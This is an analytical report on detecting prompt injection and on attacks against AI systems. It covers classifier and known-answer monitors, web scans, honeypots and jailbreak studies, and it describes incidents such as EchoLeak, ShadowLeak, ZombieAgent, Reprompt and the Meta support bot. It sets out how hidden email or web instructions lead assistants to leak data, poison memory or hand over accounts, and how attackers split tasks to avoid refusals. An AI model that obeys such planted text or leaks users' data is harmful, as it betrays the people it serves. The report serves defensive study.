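On this test the existing activation classifiers ranked 50% to 54% of pairs correctly, which is close to guessing. Text monitors did no better, including one designed to apply a policy written by the operator. Training a new activation classifier on the crossed examples raised the figure to 67% at best. For an earlier version of the problem, the researchers had tried to force the classifier to use the rule by training it on cases that differed only in the rule. This cut its accuracy to about 60%, and deleting the rule still had no effect.

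The only method that worked was letting a language model reason step by step, which was slower. The model scored 85% this way, compared with about 51% when it had to answer in one word. With reasoning, it got all four cases right in 74% of sets, but this test covered only 40 of the 200 sets, so the true rate could be anywhere from 59% to 85%.

Prompt injection poses a similar difficulty, because whether a sentence in an email is an attack can depend on what the user asked for. None of these studies tested classifiers on identical emails with different user requests. If the result for rules also holds for prompt injection, a fast classifier could screen the firm's mail, but a slower reviewer would have to decide whether a flagged instruction conflicts with the employee's request.

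### A secret word beside the untrusted text

In known-answer detection, the monitor picks a secret random string, tells a model to repeat it and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the untrusted text. If the model doesn't repeat the string, it has probably followed instructions in the untrusted text instead, and the monitor flags that text. The model used for this test, called the detection model, can be different from the one that runs the application.

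Suppose the firm checks the stranger's email this way with the string "K7QX2MB". The detection model starts to follow the hidden instruction about the contract instead of repeating the string, so the monitor correctly flags the email. The second email is harmless and comes from a colleague who asks everyone to reply with their lunch order. The detection model replies with a lunch order instead of the string, so the monitor raises a false alarm. The third email is an invoice with a hidden instruction that applies only if the user asks to pay it. Nobody has asked the detection model to pay it, so the model repeats the string and the monitor misses the attack.

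In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that known-answer detection wrongly flagged up to 10% of harmless texts, depending on the application's task, and missed up to 21% of attacks that a program had optimised. At those worst rates, a firm that received 10,000 harmless emails and 100 containing such attacks would get 1,000 false alarms and miss 21 attacks.

DataSentinel tries to reduce both errors by making the detection model easier to hijack. A model that follows almost any planted instruction will lose the secret string more reliably. Training repeats three steps:

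1. The program picks one task, such as spam detection, as the attacker's goal and treats the others as tasks for the application.
2. A simulated attacker adjusts the text that joins the harmless data to the planted instruction. It tries to make the detection model return the string while the application's model still carries out the planted instruction.
3. The program updates the detection model so that it loses the string when it reads these attacks but returns it when it reads harmless text.

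For one hostile text $c$ and one harmless text $d$, the aim is

$$\min_{D}\Big[\max_{c}\big(-\ell(k, D(i\|c)) - \alpha\,\ell(y, F(p\|c))\big) + \beta\,\ell(k, D(i\|d))\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the detection model, $i$ its instruction and $k$ the secret string. $F$ is the application's model, $p$ its prompt and $y$ the output the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model is likely to produce the given output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the goals. The attacker chooses $c$ to make the inner part large, so that both $k$ and $y$ are likely to appear. Training changes $D$ to make the whole expression small.

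Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 35,700 hostile texts, made with nine existing attacks on seven language tasks. It wrongly flagged almost no harmless texts and missed at most 7% of the attacks. It was less effective when the attacker wanted the application to do its normal task but get the answer wrong, for example by classifying spam as genuine. Such an attack needs no new instruction, so nothing distracts the detection model from the string.

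The harmless texts, such as news sentences and text messages, came from standard datasets. Office mail contains many more instructions, so the false positive rate could be higher there. Nasr and colleagues later included DataSentinel among the 12 defences they tested and found that adaptive attacks could defeat it.

### Comparing answers to altered inputs

An operator can also change the input slightly and see whether the model's answers change. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to detect attacks, assuming that they are more fragile than ordinary requests. A jailbreak that depends on exact wording may fail after a few characters change, while a question about train times will usually get the same answer.

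JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into another language and back. It sends all the copies to the model and measures how similar each pair of answers is. It then divides each answer's similarities by their total, which gives a distribution $Q_i$, and compares the distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

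$$D_{ij} = \sum_{x} Q_i(x)\,\ln\frac{Q_i(x)}{Q_j(x)}.$$

For text, JailGuard flags the input if any $D_{ij}$ reaches 0.02. With three copies, if every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence is about 0.004 and the input passes. If the third answer instead has a similarity of only 0.2 to the other two, the divergence between the first and third is about 0.85, and JailGuard flags the input. It also flags any input whose copies all produce refusals, because such similar answers would otherwise pass.

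Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 items covering 15 kinds of jailbreak and injection. It classified 86% of text inputs and 83% of image inputs correctly. Accuracy on harmless inputs was somewhat above 80%, so nearly one in five could set off a false alarm. At that rate, almost every alarm would be false when attacks are rare. Requests with many good answers, such as a request for a birthday poem, seem especially likely to cause false alarms.

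The target models were GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, both long out of date. A newer model may understand an altered attack as easily as the original, and an injection in plain language doesn't depend on exact wording that the changes could break. Using eight copies also adds eight queries per input, although four worked nearly as well. If the target is an agent, the operator has to block its tools while it processes the copies, or it could send the contract during the test.

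### Who can use them

Only a model's developer, or a firm that runs an open model on its own computers, can use activation classifiers. Each classifier is specific to one model, so its owner has to check it again after every update. Sadhu and colleagues found that, after further training of the model, refitting the classifier with ten new labelled pairs brought its accuracy back to nearly the original level. An attacker with access to the model's internals can optimise an input against the classifier, and in their tests this removed the classifier's benefit.

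The firm that rents its email assistant's model could use known-answer detection with any small open model, because the check needs only the incoming text. It could also run JailGuard if it can send the rented model extra queries. A company that sells security monitoring could offer known-answer detection to many firms in the same way. Liu and colleagues report that DataSentinel still worked when the application used a different model from the one used in training. A researcher with an ordinary customer account could run known-answer detection or JailGuard on texts she supplies herself, but not on the firm's incoming mail.

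## Attacks found on the public web and in live traffic

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. Testers can't measure how common attacks are in real use by running a trial, because they decide how many attacks to include. To estimate it, researchers have searched public web pages, set up decoy servers and studied logs of real conversations.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

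In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covers 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (site names such as www.example.com). They built 3,963 search phrases by collecting typical injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and blogs, then varying the wording.

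The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped matches that shared the same phrase, surrounding text and position, labelled whole groups where they could, and judged the remaining matches one by one. They counted a match as an injection if it worked as an instruction to a machine, not as a quotation or an explanation. They counted every match in an HTTP response header, the technical information that a server sends before a page, because such a phrase was very unlikely to have another purpose there.

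Of the matches, 12,075 (43%) were real injections. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. At that base rate, a monitor that flags 1% of clean pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every page that contains an injection.

Injections can be more or less common on the pages agents visit than in a web archive. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites should meet fewer of them. But attackers can also draw agents to their sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search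 engines into ranking their sites highly, so the average rate across the web would be a poor estimate of the risk to an agent searching for that software or service.

Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The additional cases provide more examples of what people write, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched their search phrases.

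A few texts account for most of the total. The researchers grouped injections that shared most of their words into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of cases. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, occurred 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed string forever, was on 1,018 hosts, half of all the hosts in the study. At least 733 of those hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan, since the Common Crawl search found only 285 hosts in total. A third template occurred 1,262 times on a single host, so one site owner can change the count of injections considerably by adding a line to every page.

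### Mostly site owners, and mostly against scrapers

Site operators had put 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that others had published there, such as job advertisements. Only 220 injections (1.8%) were in comments and other posts by users, although indirect injection is usually described as a stranger planting instructions on a site that the victim trusts.

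Two researchers grouped the injections by meaning and labelled the aim of each group. An injection can have several aims, so the figures in this table add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by filling its output with nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing content or personal information | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
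| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, and content protection and bot detection as defensive. The distinction is not always clear. Many injections carry both labels, and someone who tells a scraper to return random numbers may only want it to leave the site alone. Bot detection is often an ordinary precaution. For example, an employer might hide a line in an application form that tells any AI system to include a certain phrase, in order to spot automated applications.

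All of these texts are prompt injections, but most would at worst spoil a summary or a scraper's data. The theft of the contract from the email assistant belongs in the last row of the table, which has 13 of the 15,387 cases, and nine of those were only requests for the system prompt. Another 157 injections, counted under disruption, contained commands such as one to delete a database.

### Text that readers don't see

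About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as response headers, comments in the page's code and data meant for search engines. Response headers alone held 7,887. An agent that receives only the text of a page would never read those.

The other 4,608 were in parts of the page that a browser can display. In January 2026 the researchers loaded these pages to see whether a person would notice the text. They classified 2,703 of the injections as hidden and 236 as visible, and could not load the pages for 86. The remaining 1,583 had disappeared.

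The share of hidden text may be too high. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from web accessibility guidelines, but many people can read text with a contrast of 4 to 1. They also tested for text outside the visible part of the window, which could include text that a reader would reach by scrolling.

Injections can stay online for a long time. Among the Common Crawl pages that still had an injection in October 2025 and for which an older copy existed, 93% already contained one three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures leave out injections that were removed before October 2025. About a third of the displayable injections still online that month were gone by January, however.

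### Do models follow them?

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues sampled 100 distinct ones, along with a page containing each. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked all 5,200 replies by hand. The formats were plain text (the page with its code stripped out), a snapshot (an outline of the page as a browser renders it), HTML (the page's source code), and the raw response (the source code plus the headers).

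| Format | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed 8% of the injections in plain text. The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the model reads the instruction as ordinary content.

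The failed runs make HTML and raw responses look safer than they are, because a page's source code can be too long for a model to process, and a model that produces no summary can't follow an injection. But the failures explain only part of the difference. Even if the models would have followed the injection in 8% of the failed runs, the rate would rise only to about 2.7% for HTML and 2.3% for raw responses, compared with 3.9% for plain text. Some injections may also have been lost in the conversion to plain text, which would make the true difference larger.

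The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injection in about 25% of runs, and the small models did so in about 5%. In six runs, a model warned about the injected instruction but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German.

Every distinct text had the same chance of selection, whether it appeared on one page or a thousand, so the 3.9% is not the success rate of a typical injection on the web. With only 100 texts, a few effective ones could also account for most of the successes.

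The rate for summarising models also doesn't show how often agents would come to harm. The summarising models had no tools, so the worst they could do was write a bad summary. An agent told to delete files might be able to do it, but its operator may also have given it instructions and restrictions that the summarising models lacked. Khodayari and colleagues say that other tasks could make models more or less susceptible. The closest evidence on agents comes from the BrowseSafe++ trial, in which real web injections succeeded against the unmonitored agent 4.0% of the time, but that trial used a single model.

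### Google and Unit 42

*AI threats in the wild* (Google, April 2026) reports a similar scan, also of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for common injection phrases, used Gemini to classify each passage by its intent and whether it was out of place on the page, and then had people review the results. As in the other search, most of the initial matches were harmless text about prompt injection.

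Many of the real injections were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some tried to get assistants to recommend a business, and others tried to keep AI agents away. One site lured agents to a page that streams endless text. Google also found site owners who asked AI systems to add useful context to their summaries. Attempts to steal data or destroy files were few and crude, and mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

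Google nevertheless reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It published no counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. If the cases were independent, chance could easily explain a rise from 25 to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300. They may not be independent, because one owner can put the same text on hundreds of pages. Google also does not say whether it corrected for differences in size between the editions.

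Scans by security companies give more cause for concern. In March, Unit 42 (2026), the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Fooling AI Agents* on injections it had seen in the data it collects. It describes 12 cases in detail, including attempts to make agents donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to someone's account. It also analyses a more elaborate attack, separate from these 12, in a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate hidden instructions, all intended to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an ad-checking system in use.

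Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims that Unit 42 recorded, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found commands of any kind in about 1% of their injections. The two groups used different counting methods and different pages. Unit 42 did not publish a total or describe how pages entered its data, and a security company probably sees more hostile pages than a general archive contains. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the injection's author asked for, not by what happened. It therefore rates a hidden website comment telling AI systems to delete their database as critical, although Google considered a similar instruction unlikely to succeed and closer to a prank.

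Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports another collection of payloads, found by the security company Forcepoint. The attackers' aims include fraud and the theft of access keys. These cases show that people are trying to steal money and data through AI agents, but not how often they try or whether any have succeeded.

Social media is largely missing from the archive scans. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Google focused on static sites such as blogs and forums. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling, which excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google acknowledges that people have seen injections on social media and leaves them for a separate study.

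### Decoy servers

Web scans find attacks planted for future victims. Researchers use honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, to observe attackers at work. Anyone who contacts a honeypot is either scanning the internet or looking for something to exploit.

Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran four decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own computer. Many owners leave their Ollama servers open to the internet without a password. The decoys, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network, ran for 84 days up to 20 September 2026. None used a model. Two of the four gave fixed replies, and the others could also remember a visitor's earlier requests, repeat a phrase and do simple sums.

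The decoy servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of the total, so the overall count mostly reflects how many requests a few programs sent. About 79% of requests were only for the server's software version or list of models. The main text-generation function　received prompts that were 60% arithmetic questions, which were probably meant to check that a working model was there.

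Attacks on the model were a small part of the traffic. In 138 requests, the sender tried to make the model reveal earlier text from its conversation. Only 19 prompts asked for clearly harmful content such as drug recipes. In 27 requests, someone tried to plant standing instructions that would make the model ask its users for Bitcoin. Other visitors attacked the server instead, for example to read stored passwords or mine cryptocurrency.

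Visitors to an open server have little reason to try jailbreaks, because they can install a model of their choice. The decoys received 501 requests to download models altered so that they no longer refuse. The low number of harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often people try to jailbreak commercial chatbots, where they can't replace the model.

Honeypot totals also depend on what the researchers call an attack. Elzer and colleagues say an earlier honeypot, HIVE-AI, collected 16,682 attack requests in 20 days, or about 830 a day. Their own decoys each received about 870 requests a day, but they regard most of those as reconnaissance, some of it from legitimate research scanners.

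*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a broader set of decoys that imitates both self-hosted servers and the interfaces of commercial providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The commercial imitations are meant for people who already have an access key. Researchers can leave a fake key where a thief might find it, then see when someone first uses it and for what. In the first deployment, the decoys captured a program built to steal cloud passwords and keys. Three sources sent the program and tried to run it through a function for connecting AI agents to tools. This attack targeted the software around a model and did not require deceiving the model itself.

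*InferD* takes every reply from a stock of prepared answers. A real model would be slower and more expensive, and attackers could misuse it. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that visitors can expose the decoy by asking a question with a checkable answer, but expect only a small minority to try. Results from *OllamaDrama* suggest this is optimistic, at least for visitors who send prompts. A program that gets no sensible answer to a sum may leave before its purpose becomes clear, and the honeypot would then record a harmless visit.

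### Jailbreaks in chat logs

People began to share jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *"Do Anything Now"*, an early study of these jailbreaks, Xinyue Shen and others identified 131 communities that exchanged them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists some recurring methods, such as giving the model an unrestricted character to play, setting the request in a fictional world and claiming an exemption from the safety rules. Collections of shared jailbreaks do not show how many people use them.

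Chat logs might answer that question if researchers could reliably identify the jailbreaks in them. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed 2.2 million conversations from six public collections, using automatic scores for toxic language. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages were scored as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's were. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together 5% of all conversations.

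That 5% is not a jailbreak rate, because a user who swears at the chatbot counts as having tried to jailbreak it, while one who politely talks it into explaining how to make a weapon may not. Two of the six collections also came from events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants were trying to break the models.

Creo and colleagues were more interested in how sophisticated the attempts were. They compared the messages on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was to a language model. For each measure they calculated Cliff's delta,

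$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y),$$

where $X$ is the value for a random message from one group and $Y$ the value for a random message from the other. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The average was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, which means that messages from successful jailbreaks were longer than ordinary ones in about 60% of pairs.

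They conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity no higher than normal conversation, and that defenders therefore don't face an endless arms race. The definition of a jailbreak weakens this argument, because if many of the supposed jailbreaks are just rude conversations, they will resemble other conversations however elaborate the real jailbreaks were. The finding that models became less toxic is more convincing, because the main drop, in June 2023, coincided with updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though this evidence is more than three years old.

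A survey can ask people about their intentions, which otherwise have to be guessed from their wording. In one survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 168 men and 60 women said they had jailbroken a chatbot. The published percentages imply that this was about a quarter of roughly 900 chatbot users. They wanted to explore the limits, to be entertained or to get information the chatbot had refused to give. The figure is rough because people may define a jailbreak loosely or be unwilling to admit to one. Still, the survey suggests that jailbreaking is common and that much of it is done out of curiosity, so a provider that counted every attempt as an attack would greatly overstate the number of people who mean harm.

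### What providers publish

Only the company that runs a model can see all its traffic, and it decides what to disclose. Providers' threat reports mostly describe individual cases. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers avoided the model's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking steps and claiming to work for a security firm.

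A case like this is good evidence that a method works against a real product, because the provider has the logs. But we can't estimate how common the attack is without knowing how many other accounts tried it and how many accounts the provider examined. The reported cases are also likely to over-represent attacks that the provider detected and stopped. If the provider reports twice as many cases the next year, attacks may have doubled, or it may have hired more investigators.

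Published figures from monitors on live traffic can't establish the base rate either. The refusal rate of Anthropic's newer classifiers includes both real attacks and false alarms, and BrowseSafe++ checked only pages that already looked suspicious.

### Do real attackers use researchers' methods?

Before chatbots became popular, Giovanni Apruzzese and others argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that research on attacking machine learning had lost touch with how real attackers work. Academic papers described elaborate algorithms, while the people who got past systems such as phishing detectors used simple tricks. The paper recommended that researchers state what an attack costs and compare it with what the attacker could gain.

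The injections found on the web so far are mostly short, copied instructions, and the attackers in Anthropic's report relied on a cover story. None of these studies reports finding an injection that a program had optimised against a particular defence, like those in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

The web scans, however, are weaker support for the argument than they seem. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found were instructions to abandon the current task. But many of their search phrases were instructions of that kind, so the method largely guaranteed the result. An injection that reads like a normal sentence, such as a request to copy in the accounts department, would not match the phrases. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound that may also miss injections in other languages, and their search did not cover text inside images.

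Some attackers also try to avoid discovery. Unit 42 found pages that disguise their instructions or assemble them only after loading, so a search of the stored page can miss them. A site can also show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. To find such sites, a researcher would have to visit them with a real agent and compare the pages it receives with those an ordinary browser receives. All of these gaps make searches more likely to miss careful attackers than careless ones.

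Simple attacks may also be common only because they take little effort and sometimes work. Whoever wrote the military glasses page had money at stake and put 24 versions of the instruction on it. If defences stop the copied texts, attackers with similar motives have a reason to try harder, and the competition results show that people can find better attacks when there is a prize.

None of these studies covered private email, which is the largest gap for the firm with the email assistant. The stranger's message would not be in a web archive, a honeypot or a public chat log. The firm could have someone read a random sample of its own mail, but the sample might miss rare attacks. If one message in 100,000 contains an injection, a sample of 10,000 would include no injections about 90% of the time. Finding none would rule out only rates above about one in 3,300.

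## Reports of single vulnerabilities and incidents

Most of what the public knows about attacks on private email and other closed systems comes from case reports of single flaws or attacks. Usually a researcher finds a way to attack a product, demonstrates it, tells the vendor privately and publishes after the fix. Less often, a report describes an attack on real users. The wording of a report can make it unclear which of the two happened. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls its subject the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but the paper reports no evidence that anyone used it against a victim.

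### Leaks through email assistants

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles the theft of the contract from the firm's email assistant. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material and puts confidential details into a link in its reply. The employee's program automatically contacts the linked address when it displays the reply, sending the details there. The attack could expose any email or file that Copilot could read on the employee's behalf. Researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual.

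Aim Labs, a security company's research team, reported the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft says that no attacker reached customer data. It rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

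The attack got past Microsoft's injection classifier, its filter for outside links in replies and its rule on which sites the browser could contact. If the targeted firm had put marker strings in its documents, a scan for them might have caught the reply before the employee's program displayed it. The firm's own network monitor would have been less likely to catch the leak, because the data left through an approved Microsoft service.

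Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a similar attack that exploits a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a report. The attacker emails someone who has connected the agent to Gmail. When that person asks for research on her messages, the agent reads the hostile email and sends personal details from other messages to the attacker's server. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the data never passes through the customer's computer, and her web filters and computer monitoring cannot detect the leak. She can screen her email before the agent reads it, but only OpenAI can inspect the tool call that sends the data. Radware, a security company that is developing a product to protect agents, recommends comparing an agent's actions with the user's goal.

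Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The report describes a demonstration and mentions no victims. It gives a success rate of 100% in repeated tests, but only for the final version of the email. Direct requests and several disguised ones had failed, and intermediate versions worked only some of the time. The agent displayed part of its reasoning, which helped the researchers revise the attack. Radware doesn't give the number of runs, and even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true rate of 74%.

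OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way to leak data without breaking that rule. A tester who resent the original ShadowLeak email after the first fix would have seen it fail, and could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

ZombieAgent could also outlast a single conversation. If the user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT stored the attacker's rules in its memory and leaked information from later chats. The best time to catch this was when ChatGPT wrote the rules to its memory. In another version, the attacker's server sent the same email to addresses taken from the victim's inbox. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December.

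Radware again describes only demonstrations. But OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that data thefts "had already occurred". The database's entry on ShadowLeak, OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), says the flaw could have led to harm. A count of thefts based on the database would include one for which Radware's report gives no evidence.

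### Instructions that arrive later

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link that opens Copilot with a request already filled in. Copilot carries out the request and contacts the attacker's server, which sends further instructions based on each answer. A safeguard against leaks covered only the first web request. The attacker could learn the victim's location, which files she had opened that day and what she had discussed with Copilot, even after she closed the chat.

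The opening prompt did not contain the attacker's later instructions, so neither an operator who logged only that prompt nor software on the victim's computer could have determined what the attacker took. A monitor inside Microsoft's service could have captured the whole exchange by reading every response from the attacker's server and every request that Copilot sent. It would also have had to treat the opening prompt as untrusted, even though the prompt appeared to come from the user.

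Varonis, a data security company, told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025, according to BeyondMachines, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Varonis mentions no victims in its account and says that Reprompt did not affect the business version of Copilot. Five months later, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another one-click attack found by Varonis researchers, this time on the business version. The attack put emails, login codes and company files at risk.

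The Gemini calendar flaw also involved a delay. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that researchers at the company Miggo sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description. The instruction had no effect until the user asked Gemini about her schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of her private meetings into a new calendar event and gave her a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could read the new event. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it, and The Hacker News mentions no misuse.

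Google's separate model for detecting hostile prompts missed this one because the wording looked innocent (Dataconomy, 2026). Google had also added defences after another company demonstrated a calendar attack in August 2025. A monitor on tool calls might have caught the attack, because a question about Tuesday's meetings gives an assistant no reason to create an event. Monitoring outgoing web traffic would not have helped, since the data stayed inside Google Calendar. The customer could also have found the unexpected event in her own calendar.

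A monitor can recognise an attack too late to stop it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs emailed disguised code to Manus, an agent with access to the user's inbox. Manus ran the code before warning the user. This would still count as a detection in a trial that measures only how many attacks are flagged. The researchers' code was harmless, and the flaw no longer exists.

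### Attacks with victims

In February 2026 an attacker appears to have used prompt injection to tamper with a software release. The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, had set up an agent that sorted bug reports on GitHub and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and so give the agent instructions. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that an attacker could combine this with a weakness in Cline's automated jobs to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. The agent was vulnerable from 21 December 2025 until 9 February 2026, the day Khan published the finding. Khan had reported the problem privately and received no response, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

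On 17 February an unknown person used a still-valid credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without users' consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The number of machines affected may be lower, because downloads can include repeated and automated installations. Cline says that nobody received malicious code or lost data, and The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs who rated the overall impact as low. The same access would have allowed the attacker to distribute much more harmful software.

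The prompt injection is less certain than the unauthorised release. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the attack to the title of one bug report, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. Cline could have monitored the commands its agent ran. Monitors on its users' AI systems would not have helped, because the attack reached users as a software update. The Endor Labs researcher advises users to check for attestations, signed records of how a package was built, because their sudden absence can reveal an unauthorised release.

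Far more people lost control of their Instagram accounts in an attack that used no hidden text. In March 2026 Meta released a support assistant that could reset passwords. Attackers claimed to be locked out of accounts that belonged to other people and got the assistant to link those accounts to the attackers' email addresses. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that instructions for the attack spread on Telegram on 31 May and that attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The misuse had already gone on for months, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).

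Meta told the state of Maine in a notice that attackers had probably taken over 20,225 Instagram accounts, according to *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta’s AI chatbot* (Roth, 2026). Meta blamed a bug. A spokesperson said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* notes that more users reported losing access the next day.

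Meta's case counts as a direct prompt injection, but a human support worker who didn't check identities could have made the same mistake. The attackers' messages resembled those of people who were really locked out, so a classifier that used only the text would have had little to detect. Allowing only a verified owner to change an account's email address would have stopped the attack, whatever the attackers wrote.

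Attackers can also steal secrets from an AI service without deceiving a model. Over five months, the security company Dragos sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and links. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that someone later tried to use secrets from prompts sent to at least three of the providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts went through the same systems, so the thieves probably copied those too. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, because a thief who copied the prompts but never tried the secrets would have left no trace. Any customer can plant fake secrets in prompts, and this method can reveal a theft inside the provider's systems, which most customer-side monitors can't.

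### How well tests cover the published cases

These cases differ in ways that can't be seen from a single success rate. Chang and colleagues classify prompt injections by nine yes-or-no questions, chosen because each answer affects which defences can work. They apply the questions to six published demonstrations against real products and to nine test sets. In one demonstration, a public bug report led an agent to copy information out of private code repositories. In another, the attacker split the instructions between two web pages. In a third, Copilot stored a hostile rule in its memory after the user reacted to a summary.

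| Question | Six published cases | Nine test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source of the text? | 1 yes, 5 no | One set focuses on this |
| Does the attack need more than one text? | 1 yes, 5 no | Mostly no |
| Is the text hidden from the user? | 1 yes, 5 no | Mostly no |
| Would a person have to decode or translate it? | 1 yes, 5 no | Mostly no |
| Does it take effect only under a stated condition? | 2 yes, 4 no | Mostly no |
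| Does it aim to change the agent's memory or settings? | 1 yes, 5 no | Mostly no |
| Is it about the same subject as the user's task? | 2 yes, 4 no | Differs between tests |
| Does it aim to change which actions the agent takes? | 4 yes, 2 no | Differs between tests |
| Does the attacker want the user's task to succeed as well? | 3 yes, 3 no | Differs between tests |

Five of the six cases have at least one property that most tests leave out. The exception is the attack on the code repositories, which has the usual answer to all five questions marked "mostly no". Chang and colleagues chose the cases to be different from one another, so the proportion can't be assumed to hold for real attacks in general. Most of the test sets also omit stored rules like ZombieAgent's and later instructions like Reprompt's.

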